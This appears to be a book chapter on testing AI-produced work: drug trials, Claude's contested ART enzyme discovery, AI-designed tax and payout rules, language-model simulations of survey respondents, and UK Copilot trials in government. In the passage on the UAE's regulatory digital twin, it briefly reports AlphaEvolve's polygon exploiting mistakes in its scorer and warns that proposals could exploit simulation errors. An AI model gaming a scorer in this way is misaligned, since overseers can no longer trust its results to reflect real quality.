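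Clinical trials are the most developed form of staged testing, partly because each phase is designed to answer a different question. Phase 1 of a lung drug's trials makes phase 2 safer, but it can't show whether the drug works because the volunteers have healthy lungs. An independent committee of experts can also review the results during a trial and stop it if patients are coming to harm. Researchers normally register a trial publicly and name the main measurement before they begin, which makes it harder to search the results afterwards for something that looks good.

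Doctors also keep reporting side effects after a regulator approves a drug, and such reports revealed the dangers of cerivastatin. Drug approval is one of the few release decisions that can be reversed once an idea is in general use.

Patients take rentosertib and never deal with Insilico's AI, so it doesn't matter where the idea for the drug came from, just as it doesn't matter for a proof in Lean. The AI prescription renewals in Utah are different because the system itself makes a decision about each patient.

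Phase 1 trials of rentosertib started in early 2022, and the phase 2a results came out more than three years later. If AI cut the 18 months of design to one week, patients would get the drug about a year and a half earlier, in a process that usually takes a decade.

### Claude and the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model, Claude, had found something that might one day be useful for editing genes. CRISPR, an existing gene-editing tool, comes from a defence system that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists first noticed it as a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found a similar pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

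Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of them, and Anthropic narrowed these down to the 20 most compelling. One agent then noticed the repeats. The enzymes come from giant phages, and Anthropic called the system ART.

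Nobody knows yet what ART does. In drug-testing terms, it had not finished its first experiments in a dish, and the work had not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement.

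A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same enzymes. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said the group had been sharing its research with Claude. By his account in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first saw the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the RNA molecules that go with them more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and papers, and he worries that Anthropic used the drafts to train later models.

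Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not learned from users' conversations, and that its biology team can't see those conversations. The first point doesn't contradict Mestre, because his work was unpublished. ART could be new to the literature even if researchers in Copenhagen already knew of it, much as the A-Lab's materials were new only to its software.

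The second point matters more, and outsiders can't check it. Since 2025, Anthropic's terms have let it train on conversations from personal accounts whose owners allow it. A full answer would therefore need to include which kind of account Mestre used and whether he had allowed training on his conversations. An independent auditor could search the training data for phrases from his drafts and publish the result without publishing the drafts.

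Claude could also have discovered ART without seeing Mestre's drafts. Mestre says that his group found the RNA molecules by analysing data from a 2022 experiment, and that these are the same data Anthropic says Claude found for itself. If people could discover ART from those data, so could an AI, but this doesn't rule out a leak. If Anthropic published the agents' full logs, others could check whether the agents worked towards the pattern step by step or seemed to know early on where to look. Even logs with no sign of a leak would leave some doubt, because a model can use something it learned in training without mentioning it.

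The source of the idea is crucial to Anthropic's claim about Claude but hardly matters to the claim about the enzymes. If Claude was repeating Mestre's work, it deserves little credit for finding the enzymes, however useful they turn out to be. Two groups reaching the same result about the enzymes would normally be good evidence that it is real, but if both relied on the same experiment, any fault in its data could have misled both.

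A scientist who wants to avoid this kind of argument can deposit a dated, sealed copy of a draft before showing it to an AI. That would prove who had the idea first, but not that the AI copied it. The surest test, which Penadés used, is to ask a question whose answer hasn't been published or typed into an AI. This test gets harder to run as more scientists use AI to write their papers, unless they can trust the company to keep their drafts out of training. Mestre no longer trusts Anthropic to do so, and is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models.

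## Policies designed or tested by AI

Testing a policy differs from testing a drug on an enzyme because people can deliberately change their behavior in response. Taxpayers, for example, read the rules, change how they work or where they live, and look for ways to pay less. A government also can't easily use half the country as a control group. Researchers have therefore tested AI-designed policies mostly in simulations and in online games played for small sums of money.

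### Workers and a tax planner that learn together

The AI Economist, from the software company Salesforce, is an AI that designs income taxes for a simulated economy. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes an economy of four or ten simulated workers who collect wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. Each house uses one piece of wood and one of stone, and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. The workers want coins but dislike work, and each extra coin is worth a little less to them than the last.

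The workers know nothing about this world at first and learn by trial and error. The less skilled ones end up gathering and selling materials, while the most skilled buy materials and build, although nobody programmed them to specialise.

A separate AI, the planner, sets the taxes. At the start of each of ten tax years, it picks a rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The simulation then divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see what workers earn and own but not how skilled they are, much like a real tax office. It gets a score for how well the economy does and learns to set taxes that raise the score.

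Training the workers and the planner at the same time is hard. If workers face heavy taxes before they have learned to earn anything, they may learn that work isn't worth the effort, and the planner then has to learn from an economy where nobody works. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced the effort that work requires, and then the taxes. They also set the early taxes at random, so the workers experienced many different rates before the planner began to choose them.

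### What the score counts

In one version, the planner's score is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins the workers have. Equality is 1 if they all have the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. For N workers, the formula comes to:

equality = 1 − (sum of the gaps between every pair of workers) / ((N − 1) × total coins)

Here is how it works with four workers (the numbers are invented):

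| Situation | Coins | Total | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 20, 30, 140 | 200 | 0.33 | 67 |
| A tax that shares out income but discourages some work | 30, 40, 40, 70 | 180 | 0.78 | 140 |
| No tax, and the richest worker loses 110 coins in a fire | 10, 20, 30, 30 | 90 | 0.74 | 67 |

The tax more than doubles the score, even though the economy shrinks by a tenth. The fire destroys more than half the economy but doesn't change the score. Both results follow from the formula, which for four workers multiplies out to twice the poorest worker's coins, plus four-thirds of the second-poorest's, plus two-thirds of the third-poorest's. The richest worker's coins have zero weight, so they raise the score only if they reach someone else through tax or trade.

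Some voters would be happy with that and others would be appalled, but few would guess it from the phrase "equality times productivity". A legislature that used such a planner would need to decide for itself how to define the score, since most of the political choices are made there. Zheng and colleagues also tried a different score, an average of the workers' wellbeing that gives more weight to those with lower incomes.

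### The gain over the Saez formula

In 2001, the economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula for the best income tax rates, based on how incomes are distributed and how much people's earnings fall when their tax rate rises. In a very simple economy, where 100 workers each choose once how much to work, the AI planner set almost the same taxes as the formula. This is a useful check on the planner because the formula is correct for that economy.

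In the world of wood and stone, the planner did better than the formula:

| Number of workers | Gain in equality times productivity | Gain in weighted wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

The researchers gave the Saez formula one advantage in the comparison. They tried many values for how strongly the workers respond to tax and used the one that worked best, about 3. A standard statistical estimate would have been about 0.87.

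The formula fell short mainly because it assumes that one worker's choices don't affect another's income, which they do in the simulation. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less, even though none of them earned enough to pay that rate.

With four workers, the planner set an odd tax schedule, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on incomes just below and just above that range. High earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which put more of their income in low-tax brackets. The planner still got the best score.

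The best taxes also depended heavily on the map. Planners trained several times in the same world ended up with similar taxes, but planners trained in different worlds did not. Changing which workers lived on the rich side of a river was enough to change the rates. Any real economy differs from these simulated worlds much more than they differ from one another, so a finance ministry could perhaps use the method, but not the rates. Zheng and colleagues write that the results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

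### The test with human players

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported the test with people in an earlier version of the work, also called *The AI Economist*. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and put them in groups of four. The players moved around the same kind of world for five minutes at a time, under different tax systems in random order: no tax, a copy of the US federal income tax, the Saez taxes or a set of taxes from the AI planner. They earned about $11 each for half an hour, and more if they did well.

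On equality times productivity, the AI's taxes did about as well as the Saez and federal taxes, and clearly beat only the economy without taxes. In the paper's simulations, the AI's taxes had beaten the Saez taxes by 16%. On the measure that gives more weight to poorer players, the AI's taxes beat all three alternatives.

The players couldn't trade, because the researchers found no trading screen that people could use quickly enough. Trade was much of the reason the AI had done better than Saez. The planner in the simulations could also change its rates every year, while the players faced a fixed schedule. So there is no evidence that the AI's advantage survives with real people, though the tie doesn't rule it out.

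The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 games because the players had earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total, which usually meant that someone had a bad internet connection or wasn't playing. But a tax that discouraged people from working would also lower the total, so it would have been safer to drop games based on connection records alone.

People also behaved differently from the simulated workers. They blocked one another's way to the wood and stone, and trapped other players in corners.

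### A rule that players voted for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) avoided choosing a score by letting players vote. They used an investment game for four people. One player gets 10 coins each round, and the other three get the same smaller amount, such as 2 coins each (in some games everyone gets 10). Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines how to divide it.

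If returns are shared equally, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, as does each of the other three players. The group gains from every coin contributed, but each player does better by keeping their own, so contributions tend to fall over ten rounds.

Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of their 10 coins and the poor players each put in both of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three traditional rules would divide it like this:

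| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the coins each player put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues recorded about 4,000 people playing the game. They trained neural networks to imitate these players and gave the networks a simple model of voting, based on how much each player had received relative to their starting coins. An AI then tried out rules on these virtual players and learned which won the most votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added those games to the data and repeated the process.

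The final rule is close to the last one in the table, but it gives almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half of their coins. New players tried this rule and a rival, ten rounds each, and then voted on which to play again for money:

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% of 776 |
| In proportion to coins | 60.8% of 740 |
| In proportion to the fraction of coins | 54.5% of 1,744 |
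| A rule from an AI trained on perfectly selfish, rational players | 57.2% of 736 |
| People trained for about an hour to divide the fund | 62.4% of 244 |

The 54.5% figure is probably the fairest summary because it comes from the comparison with the strongest traditional rule. In the most unequal games, where the poor players had only 2 or 4 coins each, the AI's rule got 47.4% against that rule, so there was no clear difference between the two.

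The rule trained on rational players did badly with real people, and the AI Economist's policies could too, because its workers are also rational. When players started with unequal amounts, the rule gave most of the fund to the three poor players, who could outvote the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this kind of research, discusses the finding that people in such games will pay to punish those who don't cooperate, which selfish calculation also fails to explain.

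The experiment was a good test of the idea. The players had played under both rules, if only for a few minutes, and didn't know which one an AI had designed. The AI's rule could also be described in a sentence or two, because the researchers had deliberately given the AI no memory of earlier rounds. But the players voted mainly on what they had earned, and they didn't have to explain the rule to an angry neighbour or live with it for years.

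Koster and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that seeks votes could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They also say their results don't support letting AI systems make policy without people.

### Simulating people with language models

The virtual players in the investment game could only decide how many coins to contribute, whereas a language model can answer almost any question in the role of almost anyone. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), researchers have already used a society of more than 10,000 people simulated this way to study a universal basic income. The paper itself simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy.

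In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used interviews to simulate real individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. The same people then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion and family. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript and asked it to answer the survey as that person would.

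People don't always agree with themselves, so everyone answered the survey again two weeks later, and 79.5% of their answers were the same. The first version of the study became known for the finding that the simulations were 85% as accurate as this. It sounds impressive until one works out how well a lazy guesser would do on the same scale. The figures below come from the current version, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5:

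| Source of the answers | Match with the person's answers | As a share of 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the group's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| A model told the person's age, race, politics and similar details | 60.4% | 76% |
| A model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| A model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

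Always guessing the most common answer would score 75%. The interview closes about half of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency. This is still an achievement, and the table shows that describing someone by their age, race and politics, as many cheaper simulations do, adds almost nothing.

A conventional statistical model did about as well as the best of these simulations, scoring 72.6%, but it had learned from other people's answers to the same questions. No such answers exist for a new tax, but a language model can at least attempt a prediction.

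Everyone in the study also played five economic games for real money, including one much like Koster's investment game. But in these games, the interview and survey answers made the simulations no more accurate than basic personal details did. The simulated people chose the highest-earning option more often than the real people did. This is the study's most worrying result for anyone who wants to use simulations to predict how people would react to a tax.

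### Later checks on simulated people

Other tests have given very mixed results. A 2025 assessment covered 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. According to *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between people and their simulated twins averaged only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins also differed from one another less than real people do.

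Part of the contrast with the 85% figure comes from measuring correlation rather than accuracy. A simulation that always gives the most common answer can be fairly accurate, but it has no correlation with real people's answers because its own answers don't vary from person to person. The choice of measure can't explain the whole contrast, though, because the best simulations by Park and colleagues had a correlation of 0.64 with the real people on survey questions with ordered answers, such as "agree" to "disagree".

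Simulations tend to be better at comparing groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that got the direction of a difference between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. A government might use such a system to predict, for example, whether pensioners would dislike a policy more than students would. However, the system did worse than ordinary Claude models on new kinds of questions, which are the kind a new policy raises.

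The order and labels of the possible answers can also affect which one a model picks, according to work cited in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). Simulated people may not stay in character. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research on staged political debates in which simulated debaters on opposite sides drifted towards the underlying model's own opinions. A simulated town meeting could therefore end in an agreement that a real town would not reach.

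Most of these checks compare simulated answers with survey answers. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) comes closer to testing a policy, because it compares simulated reactions to COVID-19 restrictions with records of how much people moved around. Its predictions were 20.7% better on average than those of a standard statistical method, with better results for trips to shops and workplaces but worse results for time spent at home. However, the language model's training data probably included a great deal about the pandemic, including how people behaved. A fairer test would use a policy that began after the model's training ended, with the prediction published before the policy took effect.

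### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas pointed out a problem with using past data to predict the effects of a new policy. The data show how people behaved under the old rules. When the rules change, people change their behaviour, and the patterns in the data may disappear.

For example, a town might want to tax its 1,000 second homes. Its records show that owners let 200 of them to tourists for at least 70 nights a year. An AI system proposes taxing each second home £3,000 a year but exempting those let for 70 nights or more, because tourists are good for local shops. A model fitted to the records predicts that 800 owners will pay, which would raise £2.4 million.

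When the tax comes in, 500 of those 800 owners start letting their homes for 70 nights, so only 300 pay and the town gets £0.9 million. The records correctly showed that only 200 owners let their homes that often, but the others had no reason to under the old rules, so ten more years of records would not have helped.

Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its workers adapt whenever the taxes change. This is an advantage. If owners in a simulated town could choose how many nights to let their homes, they would soon discover the exemption, and the planner would learn to expect them to use it.

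But simulated people can do only what the programmer allows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's results assume nobody responds in a way the simulation leaves out. Its simulated workers can shift income from one year to another, but they can't hide it or move abroad. If the town's programmer forgot that owners can put a house in their daughter's name, the planner couldn't account for it.

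Language models could be useful here even if their predictions are poor, because their training data describes a huge number of tax dodges. The town could ask a thousand simulated owners how they would avoid the tax, and one good answer would be enough for an official to spot the loophole and close it. Not knowing how many real owners would have used it wouldn't matter much.

A pilot deals with the Lucas critique more directly, because real people face the new rule. But people can respond differently to a temporary rule than to a permanent one. An owner might not bother to find tourists for a two-year trial, but would if the tax were permanent.

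### Effects that appear only at full scale

A policy can also work in a pilot and fail when everyone has it. Suppose a city has 1,000 people looking for work and 500 vacancies, and an AI system designs a coaching course for job interviews. The city picks 100 jobseekers at random for the course. Seventy of them (70%) find jobs, compared with 430 of the other 900 (48%). The trial had a proper comparison group and shows a gain of 22 percentage points.

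The city then coaches everyone. There are still only 500 vacancies, so 500 people find jobs, as many as before. The coached jobseekers in the pilot had taken jobs that the others would have got. The real effect might be a bit better, since coaching could help employers fill jobs faster, but the pilot can't show by how much.

One remedy is to vary the share of people who get the policy from place to place. In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and their colleagues did this with help for young, educated jobseekers in France. Depending on the area, none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of those eligible got the help. The study found that part of the gain came at the expense of jobseekers who got no help, which an ordinary trial would have missed.

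Simulations have an advantage here because they can include everyone from the start. The AI Economist captured how a builder's taxes affected the people who sold him wood, which a pilot that changed only the builder's tax could easily have missed. But it simulated at most ten workers, and its lead over the Saez formula was smaller with ten than with four. Nobody knows how that lead would change with ten million workers.

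### Governments that use AI to write laws

In 2023, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law that would stop the city from charging people to replace stolen water meters. He presented the text to his colleagues without changing it or telling them where it came from, and they passed it unanimously. The secrecy was a bad idea, but the risk was small because councillors could read and understand the whole law, and could repeal it if it went wrong.

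In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a new office that would use AI to help write and revise laws, which the government expected to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The government followed this with a white paper in January 2026. *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes a "digital twin" of the country's regulations, a live computer model that would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society. Nandkeolyar reports in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos* that people would still make the final decisions.

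The Lucas critique would apply to the digital twin, because its data come from life under the existing laws. If one system both proposes amendments and simulates them, its proposals may exploit mistakes in the simulation, as AlphaEvolve's polygon did with its scorer. A separate simulation, built by other people from other data, would catch some of these proposals. The officials with the final say can protect the public only if they have time to think about each amendment, and they will have less time as amendments arrive faster.

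In November 2026, the minister in charge said that the government was still developing the system, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The government doesn't seem to have published any comparison between the twin's predictions and what happened after a law changed. It could start with past changes to laws, giving the twin only the data from before each change and checking its forecast against the result.

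Many other governments give civil servants AI tools for ordinary office work, including drafting, but a trial of such a tool provides little evidence of whether the policies in the drafts are good.

### Field trials

No AI-designed tax, benefit or law appears to have gone through a field trial with a comparison group. The AI Economist's taxes and the rule from Democratic AI were properly compared with alternatives, but only in online games. Porto Alegre's law applied to the whole city at once, so it had no comparison group. Regulatory sandboxes test relaxed rules on real firms and customers, but people write those rules.

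The closest example may be Eva, an AI system that Greece used at its borders in the summer of 2020 to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Eva used each day's results to adjust whom it tested. Its designers estimated that it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, but they calculated this from Eva's own records, without a separate group of randomly tested travellers for comparison. Eva's task was also much easier than an AI tax planner's, because the results came back within days and travellers could do little to change their chance of being tested.

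A government could run a randomized trial of an AI-designed tax. Between 1968 and 1982, the United States funded four experiments in which researchers randomly assigned low-income families to different guaranteed incomes and tax rates, and compared them with families who stayed under the ordinary rules. In Seattle and Denver, some families had the new rules for three years and others for five, which helped the researchers see whether people respond differently to a rule they know will end. The families could not lose much, because the payments came on top of what they had. A trial that raised some people's taxes at random would be much harder to defend, so an AI-designed benefit is more likely to be tested this way than the tax on second homes.

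## Civil-service trials of AI assistants

Governments have tested AI assistants on their own staff far more often than they have tested policies designed by AI. These trials are easy to arrange because the staff are already in place and a bad first draft of an email does little harm. Most measure whether officials like the tool and how much time they think it saves.

### Two trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

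Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can draft briefings, summarize long email chains, write up meetings and search any work document the user has permission to open.

Twelve British public bodies gave Copilot to 20,000 officials for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that the officials saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is much less positive, and found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive. The department's 1,000 licences were part of the larger trial, so the two reports cover some of the same people.

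| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20,000 officials, of whom 7,115 answered a survey | 1,000 licence holders, of whom 300 returned usable diaries |
| Length | Three months | Three months, with a diary for one week |
| Comparison group | None | Six non-users gave their views and five did set tasks |
| Measure | Each person's estimate of minutes saved per day | Estimates for each task, plus marked work from the set tasks |
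| Result | 26 minutes a day | Time saved on most tasks, but no robust evidence of higher productivity |

The 26-minute figure comes from a survey in which officials picked a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers. Respondents were probably keener on Copilot than other licence holders. About a fifth of all licence holders hadn't used it in the previous month, while only 2% of respondents had never used it. If the officials who didn't answer saved half as much time as those who did, the average for everyone would be about 18 minutes.

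The business department used diaries more carefully. People recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they threw away what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. These adjustments changed the average result for generating an image from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

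Multiplying the average time saved on each kind of task by the number of times people recorded it gives a saving of more than four and a half hours per person per week before the adjustments, and about two hours after. Two hours a week is 24 minutes per working day, close to the other trial's 26. The match is only weak support for either figure, because both rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

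### Reported time and observed work

The department also watched 11 officials do made-up office tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst then marked the work without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
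| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |

Both the diaries and the observed tasks show that Copilot is good at summaries. For data analysis, the diaries show a saving of about 36 minutes per task, but the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate. For slides, the diaries show no saving. The observed Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner but made far more mistakes, so a trial that measured only time would have counted their slides as a success.

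Each average covers only two or three people, so these results can't outweigh the diary findings. One slow reader could explain much of the 41-minute average for summarising without Copilot. The slide also presented the results of the data analysis, so a single mistake may have lowered both scores. The method was sound, though, and a test with 200 officials instead of 11 would have provided the best evidence in either report.

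Even a large test might give different results from the diaries, because people are bad at judging how long a task would have taken them without AI. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Newer AI tools may well speed up the work, but that doesn't make people's estimates more accurate.

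The diaries and the observed tasks also covered different work. In an ordinary week, officials could choose to use Copilot only on spreadsheets they expected it to handle, while the observed officials had to use it on whatever the evaluators set. Copilot could therefore save time on the tasks people choose for it but waste time on a typical one. The diaries also left out any extra work Copilot made for other people, such as a colleague who has to correct a muddled summary.

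Users can't report errors they haven't noticed. In the business department, 22% of diary-keepers said they had seen Copilot present something false as fact, and 43% said they hadn't. Copilot may have given some of the 43% no false information, but others may not have checked. Interviewees admitted they didn't always check work they weren't going to share.

Some staff benefited in ways other than saving time. An official with a hearing disability said that Copilot's meeting notes let them relax enough to take a sip of water without missing something. According to the diaries, neurodiverse staff (those with conditions such as ADHD or dyslexia) were also more satisfied than their colleagues. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak. The evaluators ran 14 tests on health and disability, accepting a 10% risk of a false positive in each, and got three positive results, when they would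 expect one or two by chance.

### Whether saved minutes are worth anything

In *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, an article about a separate trial of AI coding assistants, Markson writes that the business department's Copilot trial found no evidence of productivity benefits. This is accurate but easy to misread, because the evaluators say that productivity wasn't a key aim and that they collected little data on it. Their main evidence was that a handful of colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement, so the trial leaves open whether productivity rose.

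Some staff said they spent the time they saved on policy work, while others went on training courses or took a walk at lunchtime. The Government Digital Service couldn't find out how people in its trial had used their saved time.

Ministers have nevertheless linked such results to money. Markson quotes the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcoming the 56 minutes a day saved in the coding trial by saying there was "a £45bn jackpot at stake". A critic quoted by Verdict objects that saving time saves money only if the government then employs fewer people. That is true of the budget, but the public would also gain if the same staff answered letters sooner.

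The exact number of minutes saved matters less than whether officials use them well. Suppose a licence costs £25 a month and an official's time costs £30 an hour. The licence pays for itself if it frees 50 minutes a month for useful work, and even the lowest estimate from the British trials is several times that. But if officials don't use the freed time productively, saving 26 minutes a day is worth no more than saving 12.

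Later trials used better comparisons. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, adjusting for differences such as job, grade and keenness on AI. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, went further and assigned 3,000 licences at random, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

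| Trial | What it did to correct for bias | Time saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | Nothing | 26 minutes |
| Work and Pensions | Compared users with non-users and adjusted for differences | 19 minutes |
| HMRC | Gave licences at random and adjusted for uneven use and survey bias | About 12 minutes (60 a week) |

Time savings were smaller in the trials that did more to correct for bias. This may be partly a coincidence, because the three trials covered different staff doing different work. All three also still relied on self-reports. A department with fewer licences than volunteers can assign them by lottery at almost no cost and use the volunteers who miss out as a comparison group. It could then compare the two groups on things it already counts, such as letters answered or cases closed.

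### What the departments did next

The business department's staff lost their licences when the pilot ended, and some found it hard to go back to working without Copilot. Thomas and Woolgar (2025) wrote in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* that the department was still assessing value for money and environmental impact.

HMRC took part in the cross-government trial and later expanded its use of Copilot. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reports that it bought 32,000 licences, planned to reach 50,000 in 2026, and required staff to take a 90-minute training session first. Horton (2026), in *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*, reports that in April 2026 HMRC was also preparing to switch on Copilot's agents. The cross-government trial had not studied agents because Microsoft added them partway through, but officials who tried them found that the agents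 had trouble identifying which documents an answer came from.

The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, nine months before it published its evaluation. The trial hadn't covered this version, which can't search the department's own documents. The decision was probably low-risk, but the evaluation couldn't have informed it much.

The biggest expansion was in the health service. In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced that 505,000 staff would get Copilot, after a trial with more than 30,000 of them. It says the tool could save 43 minutes a day, more than any of the three trials above found, but doesn't explain how the trial measured this or mention a comparison group.

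Neither of the 2025 reports states what result would have led officials to reject Copilot. Without such a criterion, a department can treat almost any positive result as a reason to buy the tool.

### Test environments for governments

The Copilot trials used officials' real email and documents. Some governments have instead built separate places to try AI tools, where mistakes are less likely to affect the public.

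In September 2023, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order requiring the state's technology department to set up test environments for generative AI by March 2024, where state agencies could try products before deciding whether to adopt them. The state paid the first companies to take part $1 each for trials of about six months, and state employees did the testing. The state chose projects it considered low-risk because they didn't use confidential or personal data.

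The five projects covered traffic jams, road safety, a tax helpline, translation and inspections of health facilities. In April 2025, Newsom announced contracts to put three of them into use, two for the transport department and one for the tax helpline. The other two, both health projects, weren't in that announcement. The tax helpline suits this kind of trial well because most of the guidance the tool searches is already public. A tool for deciding individual tax disputes would be much harder to test without taxpayers' files.

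The US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, opened a platform called USAi in August 2025. Agencies can join free of charge, and their employees can use models from several companies to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Managers can see how much staff use each model. The companies may not train on what officials type in, and each agency must decide which documents its staff may use.

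USAi makes it easy to compare rival models on the same task, which a trial of Copilot alone can't do. But models can be removed for reasons other than their test results. In February 2026, the General Services Administration said it was removing Anthropic's models after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using them, following a dispute over military uses of AI.

Britain's NDX:Try lets organisations try a product before they buy it. *We're piloting NDX:Try* (2026) describes free, temporary access for local councils in an environment separate from their working systems. Staff of other public bodies can join if they agree to take part in user research, according to Government Transformation's *Digital and AI sandbox pilot launched for local councils*.

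The trials are strictly contained. National Digital Exchange's *Empty AWS Sandbox* sets a limit of 24 hours and $50 of computing, after which the platform deletes everything. Amazon provides these trials of its cloud-computing services, AWS, for free. This helps councils that have no money to experiment, and it helps Amazon, which would like them as customers. National Digital Exchange's *NDX:Try AWS for UK Local Government* reports that more than 50 organisations are evaluating AWS, but it does not report how many found a product that worked.

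One trial involves a tool that blacks out personal details before a council releases documents under freedom-of-information law. National Digital Exchange's *FOI Redaction* tells users to upload test documents and see what the tool removes. The most realistic test would use old requests that staff have already redacted by hand, so that the council could count the names the tool missed. But the originals contain the details the council has to protect. A council could get most of the benefit by replacing real names and addresses with invented ones and keeping the bad scans and odd layouts.

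A one-day trial can show that a tool is useless but is too short to reveal rare mistakes, so a council that buys the tool should keep checking its work.

### Testing the decisions

All these trials and platforms put the tool on trial, and sometimes the rules for using it. Hardly any test whether officials make better decisions with its help. (Whether a new model is dangerous is another question again, which government testers examine before release.)

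An AI assistant can speed up officials' work while making their decisions worse. National Digital Exchange's *Planning AI* offers councils a tool that summarises planning applications and picks out possible problems. A planning officer might read twice as many applications a day with it and be delighted. But if a summary leaves out a neighbour's point about flooding, the officer could approve a house that should not be built, and a survey of time saved would not reveal the mistake.

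In the Department for Work and Pensions' trial, 73% of users surveyed said the quality of their work had improved. But the trial covered only head-office staff, not frontline staff such as those in jobcentres. Some frontline decisions are easier to check than a policy briefing, because the department pays benefits under written rules and tribunals correct some of its mistakes.

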